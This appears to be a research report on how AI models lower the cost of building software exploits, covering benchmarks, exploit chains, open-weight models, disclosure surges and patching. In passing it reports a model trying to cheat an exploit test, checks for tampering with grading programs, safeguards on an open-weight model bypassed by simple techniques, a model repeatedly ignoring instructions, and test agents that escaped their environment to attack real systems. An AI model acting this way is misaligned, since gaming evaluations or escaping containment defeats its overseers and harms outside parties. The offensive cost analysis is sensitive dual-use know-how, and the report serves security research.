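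*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* uses a simple model to show which software attackers might target. In this model, the value of an exploit is the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers mostly ignore little-used software. If an exploit costs $50,000 and earns $2 from each of 10,000 users, the attacker loses $30,000. Cutting the cost by 40 percent still leaves a loss of $10,000, but cutting it by 90 percent gives a profit of $15,000.

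The saving would have to include the work of finding the flaw. If finding it made up half of the $50,000, free exploit building would still leave a cost of $25,000, and the attack would lose money. Attacks on little-used software might also hardly affect Google's count, and would be more likely to appear on VulnCheck's broader list.

Newcomers would also reduce each other's earnings. *Small World*, a paper on attackers who look for the same kinds of victim, finds that several attackers together always earn less than one would alone, and that the loss grows as suitable victims become rarer. This would discourage some criminals once the first arrivals had taken the easiest targets, but not a small government that wanted to watch its own critics, because it isn't competing for victims' money.

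Microsoft (2026) describes a mature criminal economy in which access brokers, malware developers and other specialists have made it easier for newcomers to enter. Yet Google attributed no more zero-days to criminals in 2025 than in 2023, so newcomers evidently found other ways to attack. But access brokers also made stolen logins easier to buy, which reduced the need for zero-days. The figures therefore cannot show what criminals would do if zero-days became cheap and stolen logins did not.

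## Experiments in which AI models build exploits

Between January and October 2026, several teams gave AI models flaws in real software, or asked the models to find them, and recorded how often the models built working exploits. Each model ran as an agent, using tools and working through many steps without a person directing each one. The reported costs range from $14 to about $40,000. Much of that range comes from differences in the target, the protections left on and the amount of human help. The rest is because only some figures include failed attempts.

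### A small JavaScript interpreter

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* how AI agents wrote exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. One of his own agents had found the flaw, and nobody had published it, so the models had no existing exploit to copy.

Heelan tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in six scenarios with different protections and goals. Each agent got ten runs, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token. A run that used the whole limit cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they built more than 40 exploits, and most of the scenarios took less than an hour.

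In the hardest scenario, Heelan left on several layers of protection, including a shuffled memory layout and a sandbox, and removed the functions that QuickJS normally uses to reach files. The agent still had to write a chosen text to a file. GPT-5.2 did this in just over three hours for about $50, though Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150 because four agents were running at once. Nobody helped the agents, but they could test every idea on a running copy of the program. According to heise online's *AI and Security*, Heelan checked the results rigorously and caught one of the models trying to cheat.

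QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is far less complex. The agents also found no general way to defeat any of the protections, and instead used known gaps, as human exploit developers usually do. All of the exploits used the same flaw, so attackers who used every one would have added only one to Google's yearly count.

### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

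Early in 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws that the model had found in Firefox. Several hundred attempts, at roughly $10 each, cost about $4,000 in total and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 per exploit. Both worked only because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's usual protections.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers because the model was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the Firefox test, in which the new model built 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. These exploits took over Firefox's JavaScript engine. To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker would still need to escape the browser's sandbox.

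Carlini and colleagues also tried the model on complete systems with their normal protections on. It found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and built an exploit that gave complete control of a file server over the internet, with no human help after the first request. But two common protections did not apply to the part of FreeBSD with the flaw. In Linux, the model built nearly a dozen exploits, each of which combined two to four flaws and required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine. It also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered protections kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

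Carlini and colleagues conclude that protections which only make exploitation tedious may become much weaker, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to remain useful. In the blog post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a researcher goes further and predicts that exploits will become a cheap commodity and the market for them will collapse. The Linux result fits the more cautious view. If harder targets held down the yearly count mainly by adding work, AI removes much of that limit, but it can't help attackers exploit flaws that give them nothing usable.

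### Exploits built from patches

Once a vendor releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits. A model that starts from a patch doesn't have to search a whole program for the flaw, so the test mostly measures the ability to weaponise a known flaw.

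The experiment used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which ran on its own rather than inside the browser. The models got the changed code, the severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after each patch, but no internet access or human help. With three attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. It then built eight working exploits from those crashes, with three more attempts at each. The first took just under an hour, while Firefox users waited 18 days for the release with the fix. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, built two exploits with its safeguards turned off.

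The second test, which used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The models started with an ordinary user's rights on a copy of Windows Server 2025 and had to gain full control. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws, for about $2,200 in total. It then built eight exploits that gave full control, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, while no other model built any.

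Weaponisation was the expensive part even when an AI model did it. Triggering a flaw cost about $120 on average, and a finished exploit cost 16 times as much. By RAND's figures, the human labour for weaponising a typical flaw cost $12,656, so the model's exploits cost about a sixth of that. The real saving is probably larger, because wages have risen since 2016 and Windows now has better protections. But the model failed to build an exploit for most of the flaws.

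People may also need to revise their judgement of which flaws are hard to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely.

### Comparing models on the same flaws

Public test sets make it easier to compare models from different companies. *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), the test divides the work into 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. V8's own sandbox stays on during the test. A program checks each capability and reruns the more advanced exploits with different memory layouts so that lucky guesses don't count.

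Mythos Preview achieved full code execution with 21 of the 41 flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with two, about a tenth as many. But GPT-5.5's average score was more than half that of Mythos Preview, at 5.5 capabilities out of 16 compared with 9.9.

A successful run by Mythos Preview typically cost about $220, and the cheapest success, by GPT-5.5, cost $14. Testing Mythos Preview cost $36,428 in total, according to gentic.news. If that total covers all its attempts, each of the 21 flaws it exploited cost about $1,700, nearly eight times as much as a typical successful run.

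The published exploits for one of the flaws worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who said he had discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit and the two of them had dismissed it as too complex.

A larger test set, ExploitGym, has 898 patched flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build an exploit, with protections such as V8's sandbox turned off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17 percent) and reached the goal in a different way in another 69. Opus 4.6 exploited the intended flaw in 15 cases. The success rate may be low partly because many crashes are useless to an attacker.

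The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. Most of these tests use known flaws, and often only part of the program. An attacker who wants a zero-day chain has to find new flaws and make several exploits work together.

### Complete chains against current software

The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of the security firm XBOW used AI agents to find three unknown flaws in Chrome and combine them into one exploit. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that anyone could pay to use. The exploit got through both of Chrome's sandboxes and ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. The work took six days and cost about $40,000 in AI charges. Google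 confirmed the flaws, fixed them and paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a single report.

The agents searched Chrome's code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine. They had also been practising for months. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full Chrome chain took two months. One version of the August chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws, but XBOW had prepared alternatives and replaced it.

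Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain. At RAND's labour rate, that would cost $420,000 to $630,000. Six days of one researcher's time would add about $5,000 to XBOW's AI charges, for a total of $45,000, or roughly 90 percent less. The total excludes the months of practice, so it is a better estimate of the cost of a later chain than of a first one.

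XBOW still needed an expert, but for much less time. If a few hundred people worldwide can build chains like this, and each chain now takes them weeks rather than years, they could build many times as many. A shortage of skill would then limit the number of exploits far less than before, even if AI never let beginners build Chrome chains.

In October, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research model had built exploits for five major platforms. The table is based on The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

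| Target | What the exploit does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code outside the browser's sandbox | The user visits a web page |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is logged in | The user visits a web page |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | Physical access to the phone |
| Windows | Crashes a server and keeps it down | The server accepts HTTP/3, a newer web protocol |
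| Linux | Gives full control over a network, without a login | The server uses multipath TCP, a networking feature |

Only the Chrome and Linux exploits let an attacker run commands of their choice. The Chrome chain used four flaws and worked on a standard installation. Vendors have patched all the flaws. Anthropic says the model needed little human involvement after the first instructions, but The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't break down what people did at each step. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model can build than of how much skilled labour it saves.

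The Linux exploit is a clear advance on April, when Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws but could not exploit any of them over a network. A better model with a different flaw got past at least some of the protections that had looked like a hard barrier, though only on servers that use the feature.

### Cost per attempt and cost per success

Researchers can't tell in advance which run will succeed, so they have to pay for many. When Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, the run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but all thousand runs cost just under $20,000. The runs also produced several dozen lesser findings.

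Pesoli and colleagues express the same point as a formula. In simplified form:

**cost per exploitable flaw = total cost of searching, checking and proving ÷ (candidates × share genuine × share exploitable)**

Suppose a team spends $100,000 and gets 1,000 candidate flaws, of which 200 are genuine and 20 are exploitable. Each candidate costs $100, but each exploitable flaw costs $5,000.

The table applies this to the experiments. For Windows, it assumes that Xiao and colleagues made three attempts at each of the 21 flaws. The XBOW figure excludes the researchers' time.

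| Experiment | One run | One success, including failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Heelan, hardest scenario | $50 | $150 |
| Opus 4.6, Firefox with protections removed | about $10 | about $2,000 |
| Mythos Preview, ExploitBench | about $220 | about $1,700 |
| Mythos Preview, Windows patches | about $250 | about $2,000 |
| XBOW, new Chrome chain | | $40,000 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview only months apart. Opus 4.6's exploits for a weakened Firefox cost about as much as Mythos Preview's exploits for a fully protected Windows system, but Mythos Preview's were much more useful.

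An attacker who needs one particular flaw to work could pay far more per success than the average. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts to trigger each of the 18 Firefox flaws, and it succeeded every time with seven of them but less consistently with the rest. An attacker who will accept any usable flaw can stick to the easy ones, but a government that has to get into one model of phone may be left with the hard ones.

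### The spread to open-weight models

A company can refuse to sell its model to suspected attackers and can watch how customers use it, but it can do neither with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months, and an open-weight model came close to that capability in about four months.

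That model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 built end-to-end exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the two models succeeded about 49 and 57 times, and the difference could be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

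The price has fallen too. According to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written news summary, Anthropic found that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. That is the price of one attack, so it isn't comparable with XBOW's $40,000, which paid for six days of searching for new flaws, including everything that failed. Le Fil IA adds that copies of GLM-5.3 without safeguards are already circulating online.

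GLM-5.3 is further behind the newest closed models. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78 percent for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32 percent on ExploitBench when NIST, the US standards agency, tested it. Kimi K3 had overtaken the best open-weight model of June 2026.

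Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones agree fairly well. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores about as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made, but GLM-5.3 then matched most of it.

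Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reach a similar conclusion from evidence on real software rather than test scores. They graded published claims about AI and software flaws by how much of the work a human did and how good the evidence was. Open-weight models took only months to match closed ones at finding flaws and proving them real without human help.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they should match GPT-5.6 Sol, which XBOW used in August 2026, sometime between December 2026 and March 2027. A group with XBOW's skills could then build a Chrome exploit chain without any AI company knowing.

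### Computing instead of hackers

Heelan concludes from the QuickJS experiment that we should start assuming that the number of tokens a state or group can use, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to develop exploits and break into networks. He could still get solutions to harder tasks by using more tokens, and the budget ran out before the models stopped finding them. The article in heise online adds that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford to repeat a $50 run a thousand times.

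The later experiments support the argument as it applies to exploit building, with two qualifications. First, more spending doesn't make up for a weak model. Several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.8 never completed a Windows exploit. Heelan allows for this by requiring the model to have a certain basic ability. Second, XBOW's experience suggests that, for the hardest targets, spending works best when an expert directs the search. With a capable model and an expert, the $3 million that Crowdfense offered for a Chrome exploit in 2024 would pay for more than 60 exploit chains at $45,000 each, if Chrome contained enough exploitable flaws.

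Heelan argues that computing can replace people only when a task meets two conditions. An agent must be able to search for solutions by itself, which requires suitable tools and a copy of the target. There must also be a fast, accurate and automatic way to check each solution; otherwise people would have to read through thousands of failures.

Exploit building usually meets both conditions. A developer can install Chrome on a spare machine and let agents attack it all night. Heelan's program tested whether an exploit had done something that QuickJS should never be able to do, such as opening a network connection. The check has to be strict, though. Xiao and colleagues reran every Windows exploit on a fresh machine and had another model look for cheating, such as tampering with the grading program.

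Finding flaws meets the second condition less reliably. Misuse of memory causes a crash that a tool can recognise, but a mistake in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, often produces no obvious sign. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could identify logic flaws, but they could not confirm these as easily as memory-safety flaws. Most of the experiments therefore used memory-safety flaws, which are a minority of Google's 2025 count.

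The experiments provide less evidence about the simple flaws in network appliances, although these are probably easier for AI to exploit. Heelan is almost certain that agents built on the models of January 2026 would produce working exploits in less than a week if given the software from a large number of routers and cameras, but he had not tested this. Even if he is right, AI saves less effort per exploit on these devices because they were already easy to attack.

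### Work inside a live network

An agent that attacks a copy of Chrome can fail thousands of times without consequences. Heelan doubts that more computing helps as much with gaining access to a company's network, moving between machines, staying hidden and taking data out, because the agent has to do part of its search on the real network. A single wrong action there may alert the defenders, who can end the search by removing the agent and may also discover the exploit.

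A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens:

**chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)**

Suppose that each attempt has a 14 percent chance of success (p). On a private copy, no failure ends the operation (d is zero), so an attacker with enough money for repeats eventually succeeds if the attempts are independent. Ten attempts would give a 78 percent chance of success. If half of all failures end the operation, the chance of ever succeeding is only 25 percent, and if every failure does, it is 14 percent. Paying for more attempts does not raise either of these two figures. More computing helps only if the agent uses it to plan each step more carefully, which raises p.

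This limit matters most to spies, who often need to get into one particular organisation. A ransomware gang can accept failure at most companies if it attacks enough of them, although each failure increases the risk that someone will identify the exploit.

Models have made progress on whole attacks in simulated networks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AsiaOne (2026), in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, reports that GLM-5.3 did best among open-weight models in tests by the security firm Irregular, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly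 ignored instructions, which would be a serious fault in an agent that has to stay hidden.

Testers can reset a simulated network after each failure, so a success in three or six of ten attempts may overstate what an attacker could do with one chance. But Lbath and colleagues mention that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and attacked several real systems outside it, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

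Heelan suggests watching whether AI can take over the work of the engineers who keep a company's online services running. Like intruders, these engineers work on live systems, where one bad command can delete a database. If companies start selling general-purpose AI agents that can do all of the engineers' work, similar agents can probably do much of an intruder's work too.

### The cost of a usable operation

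An exploit that passes a laboratory test may still fail on a target's machine. Many of the experiments used a single version of a program in a known configuration, whereas real targets vary. The attacker also has to pay for the rest of the operation, and some exploits will expire before anyone uses them. A rough way to combine these costs is:

**cost per successful operation = (cost of exploit ÷ chance it lasts until use + other costs) ÷ chance the operation succeeds**

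Suppose an exploit chain costs $500,000 to build and has a 75 percent chance of lasting until the attacker needs it. The rest of the operation costs $200,000, and half of all operations succeed. Each success then costs about $1.73 million. If AI reduces the cost of the chain to $45,000, each success costs $520,000. The 91 percent cut in the cost of the chain reduces the cost of the operation by only 70 percent because the other $200,000 doesn't change. That $200,000 is now more than three-quarters of the cost of each attempt.

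## What repair records show about the supply of flaws

Software makers can search for flaws with the same kinds of AI model as attackers, and they can repair what they find. If they repaired flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, making exploits easier to build would help attackers little. Whether they can do this depends on how many flaws exist, how many reported flaws developers fix, and how often defenders find the flaws that attackers hold.

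### Sparse or plentiful

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Suppose an attacker secretly holds five flaws in a program, and its developers find and fix 100 at random. If the program contains 200 exploitable flaws, the developers will remove two or three of the attacker's five on average. If it contains 20,000, they have about a one in 40 chance of removing even one.

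Early studies gave different answers. As Lbath and colleagues summarise them, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software, while Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or wine* (2006) found a decline in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. Both can be right, because auditing may reduce the number of flaws in one system while a program that gets less scrutiny gains new flaws as fast as it loses old ones.

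AI has revived the dispute. Some practitioners assume flaws are sparse and expect the current surge of discoveries to end once models have searched all existing code. Others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never make software secure.

### The surge in disclosures

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Lbath and colleagues analysed the public CVE list as it stood on 31 October:

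| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| People and groups credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (full year) | 2,290 (to October) |

The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. If the shares in the table apply to every record, software makers and researchers disclosed about 1,800 critical or high-severity flaws a month in 2025 and about 9,500 in October 2026.

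AI probably caused much of the increase, but how much is unclear from the records, because fewer than 3 percent list an AI system as the finder and most list no tool at all. Finders with no earlier credit received 70 percent of credits in 2026, up from 51 percent in 2025, which suggests that finding flaws now takes less experience. Vendors and open-source projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, while third parties such as bug bounty programmes issued 1.6 times as many. Code owners therefore seem to have gained the most from AI so far.

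Many of the newly disclosed flaws are old. Between July and October 2026, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025, counting only flaws in code whose age was known. Researchers could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 percent of those elsewhere, so this result covers a small part of all software.

Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date. But a rising count doesn't prove that flaws are plentiful, because people are also searching harder. For example, a program might have 1,000 flaws and gain no new ones. If, as models improve, its developers find and fix 2 percent of the remaining flaws in the first month, then 4, 8 and 16 percent in the next three, they will find 20 flaws in the first month and about 138 in the fourth. The monthly count will have risen about sevenfold, even though more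 than a quarter of the flaws are gone.

Developers could run a better test by using the same model on the same program every few months, with a fixed budget, and seeing whether it finds fewer new flaws each time.

### Who fixes the flaws

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the clearest case of an owner using AI on its own code. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks early in 2026, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla later reported that Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources.

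Mozilla built its AI search on top of its existing fuzzing system. The combined system ran many searches in parallel, generated test cases, discarded duplicates and fed the results into the usual process for tracking bugs, checking patches and preparing releases. After scanning their own code, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft also shipped many times more fixes than before. But XBOW's agents still found the three Chrome flaws for their exploit chain in August, a month after the Chrome team described its campaign.

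Outside finders have had much less success in getting flaws fixed when they report them in bulk. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes:

| Programme | How reports reach developers | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
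| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI) | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne, to June 2025 | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

The syzbot programme, which reports Linux kernel bugs found by an automated fuzzer, had a low share of its reports fixed before language models began finding flaws, so AI did not create this problem. The programmes also differ in the software they cover and the quality of their reports. Some of the 2026 shares will rise, because developers have had little time to deal with the newest reports.

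Bulk reporting can still produce more fixes. Patch the Planet and Anthropic's two sets of reports had led to 1,135 fixes by November 2026, three times as many as Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021. But about 6,000 reports were still waiting. If nobody acts on a report, attackers can still use the flaw, and more people know about it.

Pesoli and colleagues argue that repair is becoming the bottleneck. Their cost model can be reduced to the hours of work that a project needs:

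**hours needed = reports × checking time + genuine flaws × (fixing time + review and release time)**

Suppose a project receives 500 reports a month, each takes an hour to check, and 200 are real flaws that each take six hours to fix, review and release. That work takes 1,700 hours a month, or about eleven full-time people. If every report came with a working demonstration and a tested patch, checking each one might take ten minutes, and fixing, reviewing and releasing each real flaw might take two hours. The total would then fall to about 480 hours, or three full-time people, which is still more than an open-source project with one or two volunteers could manage.

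AI may also ease this shortage. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69 percent of the patches from one AI programme. Developers later had to undo only 0.53 percent of the fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, which finds and fixes flaws for selected partners.

#### Time to repair

So far, vendors have not become noticeably faster or slower at fixing reported flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, gives them 120 days to issue a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median was 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

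This median includes only flaws that vendors fixed, so it would not change if the number of unfixed reports grew. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, but some reports in Chrome's public bug tracker do. Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix a flaw when an outside report named AI as the finder, compared with 36 to 45 days for all outside reports in 2026.

### Rediscovery and the life of an exploit

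If every secret exploit faces the same constant risk of rediscovery:

**mean life in years = 1 ÷ yearly rediscovery rate**

RAND estimated that about 5.7 percent of flaws are rediscovered each year. If rediscovery alone ended a flaw's life, the mean life would be 17.5 years at that rate and 1.75 years at ten times that rate. RAND's survival analysis gave a shorter average of 6.9 years, so the table applies the same rate increases to both figures.

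| Rediscovery rate compared with RAND's data | Mean life, starting from 5.7% a year | Mean life, starting from 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.5 years | 6.9 years |
| Twice as high | 8.8 years | 3.5 years |
| Five times as high | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Ten times as high | 1.75 years | 8 months |

Nobody has measured how much AI has raised this rate, but a tenfold increase is plausible for old flaws in well-studied software. If attackers' secret flaws resemble the severe old ones that finders now report 6 to 11 times as often, their risk of discovery has risen by about as much. This estimate could easily be too high, because attackers may hold flaws that are harder to find or that are in products few people examine. A rediscovered flaw also stays usable until the vendor fixes it, typically three or four months later, or much longer if the report joins a backlog.

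A shorter life hurts most those attackers who keep exploits in reserve. If use and rediscovery each happen at a constant rate:

**share of exploits used before rediscovery = rate of use ÷ (rate of use + rate of rediscovery)**

If a spy agency waits four years on average before using an exploit, a rate of 0.25 a year, it gets to use 81 percent of its exploits at the old rediscovery rate of 0.057 a year. At ten times that rediscovery rate, it gets to use only 30 percent, and its contribution to the yearly count would fall by more than half if it changed nothing else. If it instead used each exploit within six months on average, it would get to use 78 percent at the higher rate. Faster rediscovery could therefore empty the world's reserves of exploits while barely reducing the number of zero-days in use.

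More frequent rediscovery also weakens the practice of giving vendors time, commonly 90 days, before publishing a flaw's details. The practice relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, the chance that someone else finds it within 90 days is about 1.4 percent. At ten times that rate, the chance is 13 percent. Linux kernel developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

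### The PHP flaws of 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers patched two vulnerabilities, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Every PHP version released in the previous ten years had at least one of them. According to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), PHP can leave corrupted data behind when a request to a website ends in a fatal error, such as running out of memory. A later request may then use that data, which can reveal passwords held in memory or let the attacker run code.

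Three parties reported the PHP bugs within six weeks. According to Moussouris in *PHP2Shell* (2026), the security firm Calif reported the first bug on 11 August, the cloud security company Wiz followed on 24 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause on 18 September, along with further ways to attack it. A fourth team, at the software security company Chainguard, found the same bugs with an AI model the night one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, according to Chainguard's chief executive.

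These four discoveries were not all independent. Chainguard had a hint, and Calif was working in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which gives open-source projects access to restricted models. Citing the PHP Foundation, Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI and Wiz later verified Calif's discovery, whereas Moussouris describes separate reports. Even so, at least two teams seem to have found, within two weeks of each other, flaws that had been in the code for over a decade.

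That timing does not fit a constant yearly risk. A flaw may stay hidden for years because it is too hard to find or exploit, then become easy for many people at once when a better model comes out. If this is common, the average life of an exploit is a poor guide to how long a particular one will last, because its holder might lose it soon after the next model release. But PHP may be an extreme case. It attracted attention partly because several teams found the same flaws, and nobody hears about the flaws that only one team has found.

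#### Exploitation as the missing step

*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known of the bug since 2024. Tzadik and colleagues say that proving the flaws were exploitable took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage, but that with AI models they could build working exploits for several web applications in hours. The difficulty of building exploits had apparently kept attackers from using these flaws, and perhaps also made repairing them seem less urgent.

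Skilled people had exploited a similar flaw before. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces the problem to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found the first remotely exploitable PHP flaw of this kind. Esser considered the exploit too dangerous to release, but two commercial exploit vendors, Core and Immunity, eventually developed their own and kept them private.

#### Attacks before and after the patch

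The flaws did not stay secret until the patch came out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempts to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch. The CVE identifiers leaked on 20 October, so PHP moved its release forward by a day. Half an hour after PHP announced the change, Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake. Chainguard then shipped the fix to its customers more than six hours before the agreed time, citing attacks already under way. The PHP Foundation objected and said its team had found no working public exploit.

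Most of the attempts that followed failed, at least against one set of decoy machines. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists about 209,000 exploitation attempts from 21 to 28 October, and 414 attacking addresses. Only two succeeded, both from the same address a week after the patch. The exploit has to be adapted to each server's memory, which may explain why so few worked.

The patch may not have fixed every related flaw either. Tzadik and colleagues wrote that it removed every variant of the problem, but five days later the PHP Foundation warned of another related flaw. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that exploiting it requires "a very unlikely combination" of settings, so the fix would wait for a routine release.

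### What a patch gives attackers

A fix stops a zero-day from working on updated machines, but it also reveals the flaw to everyone who didn't know about it, including people who attack machines that still lack the update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

If flaws appear at a steady rate, the number of known flaws that still work on many machines is:

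**usable n-days = flaws patched per month × months until most machines have the patch**

Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for ordinary desktop software took more than six months to reach 90 percent of companies' machines. If vendors patch 100 serious flaws a month and owners take six months to update, attackers have about 600 n-days. At 230 patches a month, in line with the growth in CVE records, they have 1,380. Automatic updates help, but probably not enough to cancel that increase. In another study, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. Shortening the six months by the same proportion would still leave about 900 n-days.

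AI-assisted repair could therefore leave attackers with fewer secret flaws and more public ones. An attacker who can get in through an n-day has less reason to use a zero-day, so the yearly count could fall even as break-ins became more common. Attackers whose targets update promptly would be least able to switch to n-days. A government that wants to read messages on a fully updated phone gains nothing from a flaw the phone's maker has already fixed.

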